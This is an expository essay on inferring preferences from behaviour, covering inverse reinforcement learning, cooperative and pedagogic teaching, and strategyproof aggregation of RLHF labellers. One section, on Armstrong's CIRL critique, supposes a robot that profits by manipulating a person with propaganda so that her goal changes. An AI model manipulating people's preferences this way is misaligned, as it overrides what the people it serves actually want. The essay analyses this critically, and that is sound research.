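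A small error about someone's patience can have a large effect. Suppose an option pays 900 now and costs 1,000 one step later. Someone who values the next step at 90% of the present is indifferent, because the later cost is equivalent to losing 900 today. Someone who values it at 91% would lose 10 overall, so she avoids the option. A learner that assumes 90% cannot explain her choice by the payment and the cost, so it has to infer that she dislikes the option for some other reason. If both sums are a thousand times larger, the unexplained loss grows to 10,000, although the learner's error about her patience is still one percentage point.

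They also show that a tiny change in observed behaviour can move the inferred reward almost to its opposite. This is less serious than it sounds. If one person chooses A 50.1% of the time and another chooses it 49.9% of the time, they behave almost identically and have opposite preferences, but neither cares much which option she gets.

All these results concern the worst case, and experimental results have been more encouraging. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites experiments by Chan and others in which a wrong model of choice caused large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the model improved. A developer may also avoid some of the negative results by excluding certain kinds of reward in advance, as long as the true reward is not among them.

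### When people respond to one another

Inference becomes harder still when each person's best choice depends on what others do, as it does for legislators. Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues (2021) illustrate the difficulty with the game of Chicken in *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Two drivers approach a crossing. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1. If both swerve, neither gains or loses anything, and if both go straight, each loses 10.

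Fu and colleagues gave their algorithm one stable pattern of play, in which driver A swerves and driver B goes straight. The algorithm assigned A a reward of 0.255 for swerving and −0.245 for going straight, whatever B does, and likewise inferred that B prefers going straight. A actually swerves only because B would otherwise hit him. If A met a driver who always swerved, he would go straight and gain 1, but the inferred reward predicts that he would swerve again.

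The algorithm will miss the conflict because it holds one driver's behaviour fixed while it fits the other's reward. A more complex algorithm would leave the same ambiguity, since the demonstration doesn't show what A would do against anyone else. Similarly, a legislator who gives way to a stronger opponent on every vote could seem to agree with him.

Fu and colleagues suggest either watching the same player against different opponents or allowing fewer kinds of reward. They tested the second remedy in auctions where the highest bidder wins and pays what she bid. Bidders in these auctions gain by bidding less than the item is worth to them, so their bids are strategic. But an analyst who knows how much less they bid can calculate their valuations. In a textbook case with four bidders whose valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 100, each should bid three-quarters of her valuation, so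 a bid of 60 implies a valuation of 80.

With four simulated bidders, the algorithm recovered their average valuations fairly accurately. Fu and colleagues then lowered the rivals' valuations and measured how much the first bidder would earn by acting on each inferred reward:

| What the bidder acts on | Original auction | Auction with new rivals |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.257 | 0.464 |
| Inferred valuation, a single number | 0.252 | 0.458 |
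| Inferred reward of almost any form | 0.223 | 0.366 |

The flexible reward fell 13% short of the true one in the original auction and 21% short against new rivals, while the single valuation came within 2% of the true one in both cases.

This result counts against the strongest form of the view. An analyst can infer values from strategic behaviour when they know the rules and how people act under them. Fu and colleagues knew both because they had built the bidders themselves. Real bidders may not follow the theory, and there is no agreed theory of how legislators act strategically.

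### Asking people directly

A survey gives the analyst a measure of x that does not come from votes. The Democrats' positions can then no longer be shifted by c, and the analyst can identify the party term from votes without assuming which votes the whips left alone. In *The Effects of Party and Preferences on Congressional Roll-Call Voting*, Ansolabehere, Snyder and Stewart (2001) compared House members' votes with the preferences those members had expressed in surveys during the 1996 and 1998 elections, and found party effects on about 40% of roll calls.

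That figure is within the range of the estimates based on votes alone, which is somewhat reassuring because the ideal points come from a different source. But the survey answers may be strategic too. Project Vote Smart, which ran the surveys, publishes the answers for voters to read, so a candidate who fills in the form during a campaign has good reason to consider how voters will react.

In the voting model, if Democrats' answers are shifted by s from their real views, the estimated party term is δ − sβ. Suppose β is 4 and the true pressure from leaders on Democrats, δ, is −2. If Democrats exaggerate their liberalism by 0.25 to please activists, the analyst estimates the pressure at −1. If they shade their answers towards the centre by the same amount to please swing voters, she estimates it at −3. The bias can go either way, so the 40% is not clearly a minimum or a maximum.

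Careless answers would also matter, even if they were honest. A short questionnaire measures ideology imperfectly, and party membership is a good predictor of what it misses. The party term will absorb some of this unmeasured ideology, so the analyst will mistake disagreement for party pressure. A longer, confidential survey would reduce both problems if members trusted the researchers to keep their answers secret.

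Constituents' opinions are another kind of outside evidence, but they show what a district wants rather than what its representative wants. Matsusaka (2025) examined why legislators vote against their constituents' views and found some suggestive, though not entirely robust, evidence of party pressure. This pressure explained only a modest share of these votes, and the legislator's own ideology seemed to matter much more. Even with good data on constituents, Matsusaka had to use Snyder and Groseclose's lopsided-vote test to look for party pressure.

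Members about to retire offer another possible anchor, because whips and voters have less influence over them. An analyst who relied on their votes would still have to assume that old loyalties had faded and that their views had stayed the same.

### Watching the same people in different company

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, develop the other remedy that Fu and colleagues proposed. They want to separate what a person herself gains from an action from her concern for the people around her. In their model, a person's total reward is her own reward plus w times the average reward of her companions. A positive w means she wants to help them, zero means she is indifferent, and a negative w means she wants to harm them.

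Suppose Ana often lends out a tool, and her choices imply that lending it to Ben is worth 1.4 to her. She may enjoy lending, or she may care about Ben, who gains 2 from having the tool. One number cannot determine both her own reward, r, and her concern for others, w. Now suppose she works with Carl, who would lose 1 by taking the tool, and her choices imply that lending it to him is worth 0.5. Then

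r + 2w = 1.4

r − w = 0.5

so w is 0.3 and r is 0.8. The calculation works because changing her companion changes one part of her reward and leaves the other alone. It also requires knowing what Ben and Carl gain or lose, so the analyst needs to observe them in more than one pairing as well.

Villin and Dimitrakakis prove a general version for people who interact over time. If the analyst observes each person in two groups, and those two groups behave differently enough, the behaviour determines w exactly and each person's own reward up to a constant. With just one more person than the activity needs, three overlapping groups can include everyone at least twice.

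In tests on simulated agents, errors were scaled so that random guessing scores 1. In random three-player games, the main method estimated w with an error of 0.024 with data on four agents in every possible group of three, and 0.352 with data on only one group. Another method had an error of 0.059 even with a single group. That method assumes a particular form of noisy rationality, which the simulated agents did follow, so a correct assumption about how agents choose can apparently make up for some missing data.

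Villin and Dimitrakakis also simulated a kitchen in which two of three slightly hostile chefs work each shift. They used several methods to infer what each chef wanted from the chefs' behaviour, then used the results to build an AI partner whose level of concern for its colleague they could set. With their own method and data on all three pairs of chefs, the partner behaved almost exactly as intended. With an older method and data on only one pair, raising the partner's intended concern did not make its colleague better off, and sometimes made things worse, because the partner was trying to give its colleague things the colleague did not want.

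The data this requires would be hard to collect from people. The same individuals have to appear in several groups, know what the other members want, and care equally about all of them. The analyst also needs an accurate model of the environment, which Skalse and Abate found to be a serious weak point. Office teams and legislative committees change their membership often enough to provide the groups. But a senator does not care equally about every colleague, and a senator who changes committees usually works on a different subject afterward.

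Changing a person's companions also does not reveal whether she is acting to influence the learner, because the learner is the same in every group. To find out, a developer would have to vary the learner, for example by telling a labeller that her ratings will count fully one month and hardly at all the next, then comparing the two sets of ratings. A labeller who exaggerates to steer the model would have little reason to do so in the second month, though she might also have little reason to read the outputs carefully.

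## The view that people who anticipate the learner will teach it

On the optimistic view, a person who shares a machine's objective and knows that it is learning from her will choose actions that reveal more about what she wants than her ordinary behaviour would. She has no reason to mislead the machine, whereas a labeller who knows that her ratings will shape a model may exaggerate them. The person's foresight helps the learner if the learner interprets her actions correctly.

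### One reward, and one person who knows it

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) model the situation as a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on preferences that only the person knows. The robot starts with a probability for each possible reward and updates these probabilities as it watches her. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that she acts as if she were alone. A person acting that way would make her coffee as efficiently as possible and never show the robot where she keeps the spare supplies.

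In their worked example, the person first makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot initially treats every θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she ignores the robot, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that assumes she is maximising her immediate reward concludes that θ is below 0.5, takes the average of 0.25, and makes 90 staples worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot concludes that she is indifferent and makes 50 of each, which raises the total by about 4, to 51.

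In general, one of each yields 51 and two staples yield 92(1 − θ), so one of each is better than two staples when θ is above 41/92 and, by symmetry, better than two paperclips when θ is below 51/92. Someone who ignored the robot would have reason to make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5. The best demonstration is therefore not always the best behaviour, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that developers should expect experienced users to depart from the behaviour that IRL assumes. The robot infers that θ is exactly 0.5, which is slightly wrong but harmless here because making 50 of each is a good choice across the whole range.

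In another experiment, a simulated person steered a robot around a grid, with 500 randomly drawn reward functions. Demonstrations designed to be instructive taught the robot more than expert demonstrations on all three measures. An expert heads straight for the best spot and stays there, so the robot learns little about anywhere else.

### A detour across the grass

Teaching can also backfire, as in this example on a smaller grid. A robot wants to know whether it may cross grass. The person can walk to her goal in four steps along a pavement, or take a six-step detour that crosses two squares of grass. Each step lowers her reward by 1, and each square of grass lowers it by a further 2 if walking on it does harm. The robot considers harm and no harm equally likely, and assumes she follows the Boltzmann rule with λ = 1.

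The pavement route is worth −4. The detour is worth −6 if grass is harmless and −10 if it is harmful, so she would take it with probability 0.12 in the first case and 0.002 in the second. If the robot sees her take the detour, it becomes 98% sure that grass is harmless. If she takes the pavement, the probability that grass is harmless falls only from 50% to 47%, because she would probably have gone that way in either case. Someone who wants the robot to know that grass is safe therefore has good reason to walk the extra two steps.

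Suppose the robot also considers a third possibility, that she enjoys walking on grass and gains 2 from each square. The detour would then be worth −2, and she would take it with probability 0.88. Starting from equal probabilities for all three, a robot that takes the detour at face value becomes 88% sure that she enjoys grass and 12% sure that she considers it harmless. Its average estimate of the value of a square of grass is 1.75. This outweighs the penalty for a step, so by this estimate the robot would do better to keep walking back and forth on the lawn than to go anywhere.

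She misjudged what the robot was unsure about. If she had known about the third possibility, staying on the pavement would have been the better choice, and the robot would then have assigned a 44% probability to grass being harmless.

People do take such detours. In *Showing versus Doing*, first presented in 2016, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026) had 60 people cross a grid of coloured tiles, some of which lost them points. One group simply played, while the other also earned whatever a partner scored after studying their path. People in the second group walked over several colours of safe tile and returned to earlier squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 in the first group. A standard IRL algorithm learned the true rewards better from the second group's paths. However, Ho and colleagues had constrained the algorithm so that no tile except the goal could have a positive value,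 so it could not mistakenly conclude that someone enjoys grass.

### A learner that expects to be taught

In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) propose that the learner should take into account that the person may be teaching it. A pedagogic person chooses her actions partly for what they will convey. A literal learner ignores this, whereas a pragmatic learner infers why someone trying to convey something would have chosen this action over the alternatives.

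In the grass example with two possibilities, suppose a pedagogic person chooses each route in proportion to how strongly it would lead a literal learner to the truth. If grass is harmless, she takes the detour 68% of the time, and if it is harmful, 4% of the time. The two learners then assign these probabilities to grass being harmless:

| Route she takes | Literal learner | Pragmatic learner |
|---|---|---|
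| Detour over the grass | 98% | 95% |
| Pavement | 47% | 25% |

The main difference is in the second row, where a pragmatic learner treats the missing detour as evidence, because a teacher who knew the grass was safe would probably have shown it.

Fisac and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated kitchen where a person and a robot cook together and only the person knows the recipe. In one case the robot initially expects salad, but the person wants soup. She waits when she could have added spinach. A pragmatic robot concludes that she wants soup, since a person making salad would have used that turn to add the spinach. A literal robot sees the same actions and fails to work it out. With four possible recipes, the pairs cooked the right one this often:

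| Reliability of the person (λ) | Expert and literal robot | Teacher and pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 29% |
| 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| 5 | 46% | 97% |
| perfect | 71% | 100% |

No human took part, and the simulated teacher followed exactly the model that the pragmatic robot assumed. The person and the robot must also share a convention. Fisac and colleagues point out that pressing a blue button to request a red object works if both sides expect it. If only one side expects it, every request produces the wrong object.

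Computing these strategies used to be a serious obstacle. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reduced the computation by an exponential factor, and *AssistanceZero* (2025) tackled a game with roughly 10⁴⁰⁰ possible rewards, where earlier games had about ten. Another objection is that the game leaves out the limits on what people can communicate. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) notes that an efficient solution might simply have the person transmit the reward's parameters to the machine. People cannot do that with their own values, and finding a workable substitute is much of the problem.

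### When the learner has limits of its own

A teacher may also need to know what the learner is willing or able to do. Tschiatschek, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Learner-aware Teaching*, give the example of teaching a vegetarian to cook by demonstrating roast chicken. In their simulations, stars are worth 1.0 and pluses 0.9, but one learner avoids the areas around the stars. If the teacher ignores this and demonstrates collecting stars, the learner earns an average reward of 0.01. The learner earns 7.20 if the teacher takes its limits into account, compared with about 8 for a learner without those limits.

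The teacher does not have to know the learner's limits in advance. In a related test, a teacher who watched the learner's attempts and adjusted her demonstrations brought the learner to 7.50 by the third round, compared with the 7.62 that full knowledge of its limits would have yielded.

This kind of teaching can also mislead an outside analyst. A good teacher of the star-avoiding learner demonstrates collecting pluses even though she values stars more. An analyst who takes her demonstration at face value will wrongly conclude that she prefers pluses.

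### Which mistake costs more

A developer usually can't tell whether a given user is teaching. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove that when person and robot share a reward, the four possible pairings always rank like this, with ties allowed:

1. pragmatic learner, teaching person
2. literal learner, teaching person
3. literal learner, non-teaching person
4. pragmatic learner, non-teaching person

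The proof takes three steps. The pragmatic learner is by definition the best response to a teaching person, so with her it does at least as well as the literal learner. A teaching person has adjusted her behaviour to suit the literal learner, so that learner does at least as well with her as with someone who isn't teaching. And the literal learner is the best response to someone who isn't teaching, so with that person it does at least as well as the pragmatic learner. A learner that wrongly assumes the person is teaching therefore does no better than one that fails to notice teaching.

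In the grass example, someone who isn't teaching but knows that grass is harmless takes the pavement 88% of the time. The literal learner then remains close to undecided, but the pragmatic one becomes 75% sure that grass is harmful.

Milli and Dragan then tested the pairings on Ho and colleagues' coloured-tile data. The literal learner did slightly better than the pragmatic learner even with people who were trying to teach, though the difference was not statistically significant. One reason is that people vary. The teaching model was the better fit for only 70.0% of people in the teaching group, while the non-teaching model was the better fit for 89.7% of the other group. Simulating this mixture lowered the pragmatic learner's accuracy to 90%, which was still higher than the literal learner's. The rest of the shortfall must come from other ways in which real teachers depart from the model,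 which Milli and Dragan could not identify.

A model that predicts people's actions better won't necessarily infer their preferences better. In one example, nine demonstrations come from people with one of two preferences. Six of the demonstrations are each possible under only one preference. The other three are ambiguous, and one of them came from the first preference and two from the second. A model that treats ambiguous demonstrations as equally likely under both preferences gives the three correct preferences a joint probability of 1/8, or 0.125. A model that treats them as twice as likely under the second preference gives 4/27, or 0.148. Yet the first model predicts the nine demonstrations four times as well, because it is more accurate about the six unambiguous ones, which already reveal the preference.

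Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, reply that a literal learner can be impossible to correct. In their example, a person and a robot each have one block left to place. Shape A needs both blocks at the side, and shape B needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose the robot initially gives A a probability of 20%. A person who wants A puts her block at the side, but a person who wants B and isn't teaching would do the same half the time. The literal robot therefore raises the probability of A only to 33% and completes B. If she puts her block on top, the robot completes B too, so she cannot get shape A. A pragmatic robot infers that she wants A when she puts her block at the side, because a teacher who wanted B would have put it on top to remove all doubt.

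They argue that this responsiveness is valuable whether or not the model of the person is accurate, but their own example suggests otherwise. If 20% of people want A, the literal robot builds the wrong shape 20% of the time, whether or not people teach. The pragmatic robot is always right with teachers, but it is wrong with 40% of non-teachers, because half of the 80% who want B start at the side. It therefore does better overall only if more than half of people teach. If 70% do, it is wrong 12% of the time, but this assumes that they teach exactly as the model predicts, which Milli and Dragan's results give reason to doubt.

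### How well real people teach

Recent experiments suggest that many people need help to teach well. In *Training People to Reward Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025) gave novices guidance on teaching a robot a movement with only eight demonstrations. The guidance improved the robot's learning by 89% on the skill the novices had practised and by 70% on skills they had not.

Teachers often find it hard to know what a learner has already understood. Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026), in *What Do You Think I Think?*, asked people to teach a virtual learner a rule for sorting cards. One version of the learner tracked what the teacher probably thought it knew, and corrected her when she seemed to be wrong. The 30 people analysed chose more informative cards after feedback from this version than after feedback from two simpler ones. They also found its feedback more useful, but they did not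 finish their sessions reliably faster.

*ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2026) studies comparisons, the kind of data used in RLHF. A learner that chooses its own yes-or-no questions can expect to rule out at most about half of the remaining possibilities with each answer. A teacher who knows the answer can pick a comparison that rules out more. In simulation, an ideal teacher needed about half as many rounds as a learner asking its own questions. Much of that advantage disappeared when four teachers took turns without knowing what the others had taught.

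In a later study, 101 people taught a simulated robot to lay a table, alternating with a hidden co-teacher. The robot's final estimate of the goal was better when it showed people something it had learned, chosen to correct their likely misconceptions. The average improvement was 0.30 standard deviations of the differences between conditions. If those differences are normally distributed, about 62% of people would get a better result with this help than without it. The study also included rounds in which the robot chose the questions, but the paper does not analyse them, so the evidence that teaching works better than answering questions still comes from simulated teachers.

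All three experiments asked people to teach, so they cannot show how often people would teach unprompted. A developer who doubts that people will teach can design the learner to gather more information through its own actions. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) describes a robot that unlocks doors in a maze while a person heads for a target unknown to the robot. The robot can learn about the target by changing which doors are open and observing the person's ordinary choices of route.

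### When the machine can change what she wants

The game assumes that the person already knows her reward and that nothing the robot does can alter it. Stuart Armstrong questions this in *Biased reward-learning in CIRL*. Suppose the robot can begin by manipulating her, for example with effective propaganda. She will pursue one goal from then on if it does, and another if it doesn't. A robot that expects to score 10 on the first goal and 4 on the second does better by manipulating her, and it can then serve the new goal faithfully.

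The robot could avoid this by classing her later behaviour as the product of manipulation, but Armstrong and Mindermann proved that it cannot tell from her behaviour alone which goal is really hers. A commenter called this a fairly minor failing, since nobody can expect a machine to work out what a person wants when she cannot do so herself. That seems too generous, because in Armstrong's example she may have had a clear goal before the robot acted, and the robot gained by replacing it.

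### When interests diverge

People who anticipate how a robot will learn do best by teaching it only because they share a reward with the robot. If a robot serves several people who disagree, each has a reason to exaggerate their preferences, like the labeller who overstated her preference for style A. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the case of people with competing objectives to future work.

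Even one person can mislead the robot if her interests conflict with its purpose. Suppose a park authority uses the robot to find lawns that people are willing to cross, so that it can fence them off. A woman who crosses the grass every day and wants to keep doing so stays on the pavement while the robot is watching. The literal learner lowers its probability that she considers grass harmless from 50% to 47%. The pragmatic learner lowers it to 25%, because it assumes that if she considered grass harmless, she would have crossed it to show the robot.

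## The view that incentives should be changed so that honesty pays

If the park authority promised to keep its lawns open, the woman who avoids the grass would have no reason to mislead the robot. On this view, a developer should choose a learning procedure that nobody gains by misleading, instead of trying to see through deception afterwards. Economists call this kind of work mechanism design, and they call a procedure strategyproof if no participant can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do.

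### Averages and medians

Suppose five labellers report how formal they want a chatbot to be, where 0 is very casual and 1 is very formal. Their ideals are 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, and each wants the result to be as close to her own ideal as possible. If the developer takes the average and everyone is honest, the result is 0.5. But the last labeller can report 2.9 instead of 0.9, which raises the total from 2.5 to 4.5 and the average to her ideal of 0.9.

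The median of the honest reports is also 0.5, and it stays there if she reports 2.9. She can move it only by reporting a number below 0.5, which would take the result further from her ideal. Likewise, the labellers at 0.2 and 0.3 can move it only by reporting a number above 0.5, which would take the result further from their ideals. The labeller at 0.5 already has the result she wants.

Limiting reports to the range from 0 to 1 does not make the average strategyproof. The two lowest labellers would report 0, the two highest would report 1, and the middle one would report 0.5. The average is then 0.5 again, and no labeller can get a result she prefers by changing her report. Users get the same chatbot as if everyone were honest, but a developer who reads the reports as preferences will think the labellers are far more divided than they are.

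Using the median would also remove the tactics in the small legislature that faced a killer amendment. If every member named a position and the chamber adopted the median, nobody could get a better policy by naming a false one. Members whose constituents read the reports might still misreport, though, because the median rule removes only the incentive to misreport in order to influence the result.

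### What Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved

The median works here because everyone's preferences have a single peak, so a labeller likes a result less the further it is from her ideal in either direction. Without such a restriction, people may rank the options in any order. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed in the 1970s that if a rule picks one winner from such rankings and can produce at least three different winners, either one person always gets her favourite or somebody can sometimes gain by misreporting.

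Gibbard later extended the result to rules that use chance. Such rules can be strategyproof only if they amount to a lottery over rules that each either let one person decide the outcome or allow only two outcomes.

Majority voting between two options gives you no reason to misreport your preference, because voting for the option you like less can only help it win. With three or more options, you can help your favourite by ranking its closest rival below options you like even less.

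### The voting rule inside RLHF

RLHF gives labellers an opportunity to do that. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that a single reward fitted to pooled comparisons from people who disagree ranks outputs by a voting rule called the Borda count. This is the average share of comparisons an output wins against the other outputs. The proof assumes unlimited data and that every pair is equally likely to be compared.

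Suppose three labellers compare four answers without making mistakes. Two rank them A, B, C, D, and the third ranks them B, A, C, D.

| Share of comparisons won | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone honest | 89% | 78% | 33% | 0% |
| Third labeller puts A last | 67% | 78% | 44% | 11% |

If the developer trains the chatbot to give the highest-scoring answer, the third labeller's lie changes that answer from A to B. Siththaranjan and colleagues derived this incentive from voting theory and did not test whether labellers act on it.

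The Borda count also takes little account of how much people care. In their example, a chatbot gives advice on college admissions, and most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose these users make up 80% of the total, and the information lowers each one's utility by 1 but raises each low-income student's by 10. Average utility rises by 1.2, but the information loses 80% of its comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

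Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average utilities from such comparisons, because a comparison records which output a person prefers but not by how much. They propose a reward model that estimates a range of scores for each output. These estimates can show a developer where labellers disagree, but they do not remove the incentive to lie.

### Several people and one robot

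Similar problems arise when people demonstrate what they want. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which one person and a robot share a reward, to several people whose rewards differ. The people demonstrate first, and the robot then tries to maximise their combined reward. Each person cares about what she earns while demonstrating and about what the robot does afterwards. If those earnings matter little to her, her demonstration works like a vote, and Gibbard's theorem applies. The robot's procedure must then let one person decide, restrict the robot to two courses of action, or give somebody a reason to mislead it.

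They tested this on a common IRL method, which pools everyone's demonstrations and looks for a reward that would lead the robot to visit each kind of place as often as the people did on average. Suppose the robot divides 40 steps between blue and green squares. Ana wants it to spend 30 on blue, and Ben wants 24. If both demonstrate honestly, the robot aims for 27. But if Ana spends 36 steps on blue and Ben stays honest, the average is 30, which is what she wants. An analyst would conclude from her demonstration that she likes blue more than she does.

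In their experiment, two simulated people each walked 40 steps on a five-by-six grid with three features that a person might value. One valued two of the features, with weights of 0.9 and 1, and did not care about the third. Her best strategy was to demonstrate honestly when her partner cared only about a feature she also liked. When her partner cared only about the third feature, an approximate solver found a different path that served her better, and the robot inferred a different reward from that path.

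Developers cannot rely on such lies being too hard to work out. In a second paper with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) show that a computer can quickly find the best lie by solving a standard least-squares problem. People would not need to do the mathematics, since the basic tactic is to act as though you like something more than you do.

### When a false demonstration costs something

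People have less reason to lie when their demonstrations have real consequences for them. Suppose a person's favourite option is worth 10 to her every time she chooses it, and no other option is worth more than 9. The robot will watch her and then act once. Each false demonstration loses her at least 1, and changing the robot's action can gain her at most 10, so she never benefits from giving more than ten. If she gives more than 20 demonstrations in all, most will be honest, and a robot that counts her most frequent choice as her vote will learn her favourite. The first Fickinger paper proves a general version of this result.

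Smaller penalties for lying also help. Suppose three people vote for one of three options, with ties broken at random. One person values the options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. One of the others votes for her second choice and the other votes for her third. If she votes honestly, the result is a three-way tie, worth 0.33 to her on average. If she votes for her second choice, it wins, which is worth 0.4. But if she also receives the option she votes for during the demonstration, she loses 0.1 there by lying and gains only 0.07 from the result of the vote. Fickinger and colleagues calculate that giving the demonstration as much weight as the robot's action reduces the share of possible preferences open to manipulation from a third to a ninth.

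In their grid experiment, however, the strategic person became honest only when her demonstration mattered about 100 times as much to her as the robot's later behaviour. Such a weighting is plausible for someone whose ordinary work a robot happens to observe, but much less so for a labeller who spends a few seconds on a comparison that may affect a chatbot used by millions.

Fickinger and colleagues also apply the idea to Tay, a Twitter chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016. Within 24 hours, pranksters had taught it to make racist remarks. They suggest that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where such remarks have consequences. But those accounts show what people are willing to say in front of an employer. The consequences that discourage people from lying to the chatbot also give them a reason to please their employer, so the developer learns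 an induced preference.

An honest demonstration also reveals only a person's favourite action. Suppose one person values three actions at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle action has the highest total value, but neither person would demonstrate it. Fickinger and colleagues therefore propose a robot that carries out a person's choice only if she has not chosen that action before, which encourages her to work through the actions from best to worst. The robot learns her ranking but not how much she values each action, and in the worst case the best possible total is roughly √(M log M) times what the robot achieves, where M is the number of actions.

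### How much damage one labeller can do

Kleine Buening and colleagues study the same conflict in RLHF. They assume each labeller's reward is a weighted sum of known features of an output, such as its accuracy or length. Existing methods then estimate each labeller's weights and combine them.

Suppose the developer adds up five labellers' rewards and caps each weight at 1. Four of the labellers care only about accuracy, with a weight of 0.25 each. The fifth cares only about mentions of her home town, with a weight of 1. The first answer scores 9 for accuracy and 0 for everything else. The second scores 0 for accuracy, 0.1 for mentioning her town, and 10 for bullet points, which nobody cares about. If everyone is honest, the first answer wins by 9 to 0.1. But if the fifth labeller claims to care only about bullet points, with a weight of 1, the second answer wins by 10 to 9, even though it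 is really worth only 0.1 to the group.

Kleine Buening and colleagues use an example of this form to prove that a single strategic labeller can make the output of one existing method almost worthless. But this is a worst case, and it relies on the honest labellers reporting such small weights. If the developer rescaled everyone's weights to the same overall size, the four would win by 36 to 10, which would block this lie but not all others.

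Another existing method maximises the reward of the worst-off labeller, which gives people a reason to seem worse off than they are. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' example, one answer is worth 0.5 to each of two labellers, and a second is worth 0.75 to one and 0.375 to the other. The method picks the first answer. But if the labeller who values the second at 0.75 pretends to dislike a feature of the first, so that it seems worth 0 to her, the method switches to the second.

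They then use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to show that preventing lies can greatly reduce the total reward. In the worst case, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total, where k is the number of labellers. Suppose five labellers each have a different favourite answer, which they value at 1 and the others value at almost nothing, and all five value a sixth answer at 0.99. The sixth answer gives a total of 4.95, but a rule that lets one labeller decide will choose that labeller's favourite, for a total of about 1. More data would not help, because the rule would still have to ignore the other four.

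### The pessimistic median

To avoid this result, Kleine Buening and colleagues also assume that the model can set the average level of each feature independently of the others. The best policy then pushes each feature as far as possible in one direction, which depends only on whether the feature's combined weight is positive or negative. Labellers are in effect voting between two options on each feature, and majority voting between two options is strategyproof.

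Their method, called Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has five steps:

1. Estimate each labeller's weights by finding the ones that make her comparisons most probable. (This is the maximum likelihood estimate, or MLE.)
2. Work out which other weights are also plausible given her comparisons. The range narrows as she makes more of them.
3. Choose one plausible set of weights for each labeller and take the median for each feature. Do this for every possible combination of choices.
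4. Score each policy by the lowest reward it would earn under any of those medians.
5. Choose the policy with the highest score.

In an example where humour is the only feature, three labellers have estimated weights of −0.4, 0.3 and 0.8. If each estimate could be off by 0.2, the median is between 0.1 and 0.5. It must be positive, so the method makes the chatbot as funny as possible. If each estimate could be off by 0.4, the median is between −0.1 and 0.7. More humour might then be unwelcome, so the method leaves it at a neutral level.

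This caution leaves some reason to lie. In the second case, the middle labeller wants more humour and can get it by answering as though her weight were 1 instead of 0.3. The median then has to be between 0.4 and 1.2, and the chatbot becomes funny. With more data, her honest answers would have been enough. The method is therefore only approximately strategyproof. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the most she can gain by lying is

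κ√(d/n)

where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons she makes. Halving the possible gain takes four times as many comparisons. The coverage term κ is small when her comparisons are informative about every policy the model might adopt. Good policies alone are not enough, because a lie could push the model towards any of them.

With the same omissions, the loss compared with the best policy is at most

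√(d/k) + κ\*k√(d/n)

where κ\* measures coverage of only the best policy. The first part shrinks as the developer adds labellers, but the second grows unless each labeller also makes many more comparisons. With 10 features and 100 labellers, the first part is 0.32. If κ\* is 1, getting the second part down to 0.32 takes a million comparisons from each labeller. These are upper limits on the error, and the method may do much better in practice, but they give little assurance at realistic amounts of data.

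The first part also assumes that the median approaches the average as more labellers join. This is true if preferences are symmetric around the average, but the proof does not hold for lopsided preferences. In the Pell Grant example, the median value of the information is −1 and the average is 1.2, and adding more users from the same population will not bring the two together.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the same limit on the loss applies if labellers exaggerate in whatever way benefits them most under this method, because none of them gains by reporting a like as a dislike. The developer can therefore trust the direction of each reported preference but not its strength. This is enough to choose a policy under the paper's assumptions, although the reports don't accurately record what people want.

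### Picking a labeller at random

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study a wider family of strategyproof rules. They treat the chatbot's work as a long series of choices between two responses, and let the labellers vote on each choice separately. One rule is to follow the majority, and another is to pick a labeller at random each time and follow her choice. Under the random rule, a labeller has no reason to lie, because her answer matters only when the developer picks her, and then she gets what she asked for.

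The developer does not have to run the lottery, because a single model can reproduce it to any desired accuracy by giving each response with a suitable probability. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that ordinary RLHF already works like such a lottery if the training questions match those the chatbot will face. If labellers also never make mistakes, RLHF is strategyproof.

This is compatible with the result about the Borda count because the two describe different uses of the reward. In the Borda example, the chatbot always gives the highest-scoring answer, so a labeller can help B by ranking A last. In the lottery, the chatbot's choice between any two responses varies with the labellers' votes on that pair. Ranking A below C and D would make the chatbot give C and D more often, which the labeller does not want. A developer might therefore reduce the incentive to lie by training the chatbot to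 reflect the spread of opinion instead of always giving the highest-scoring answer.

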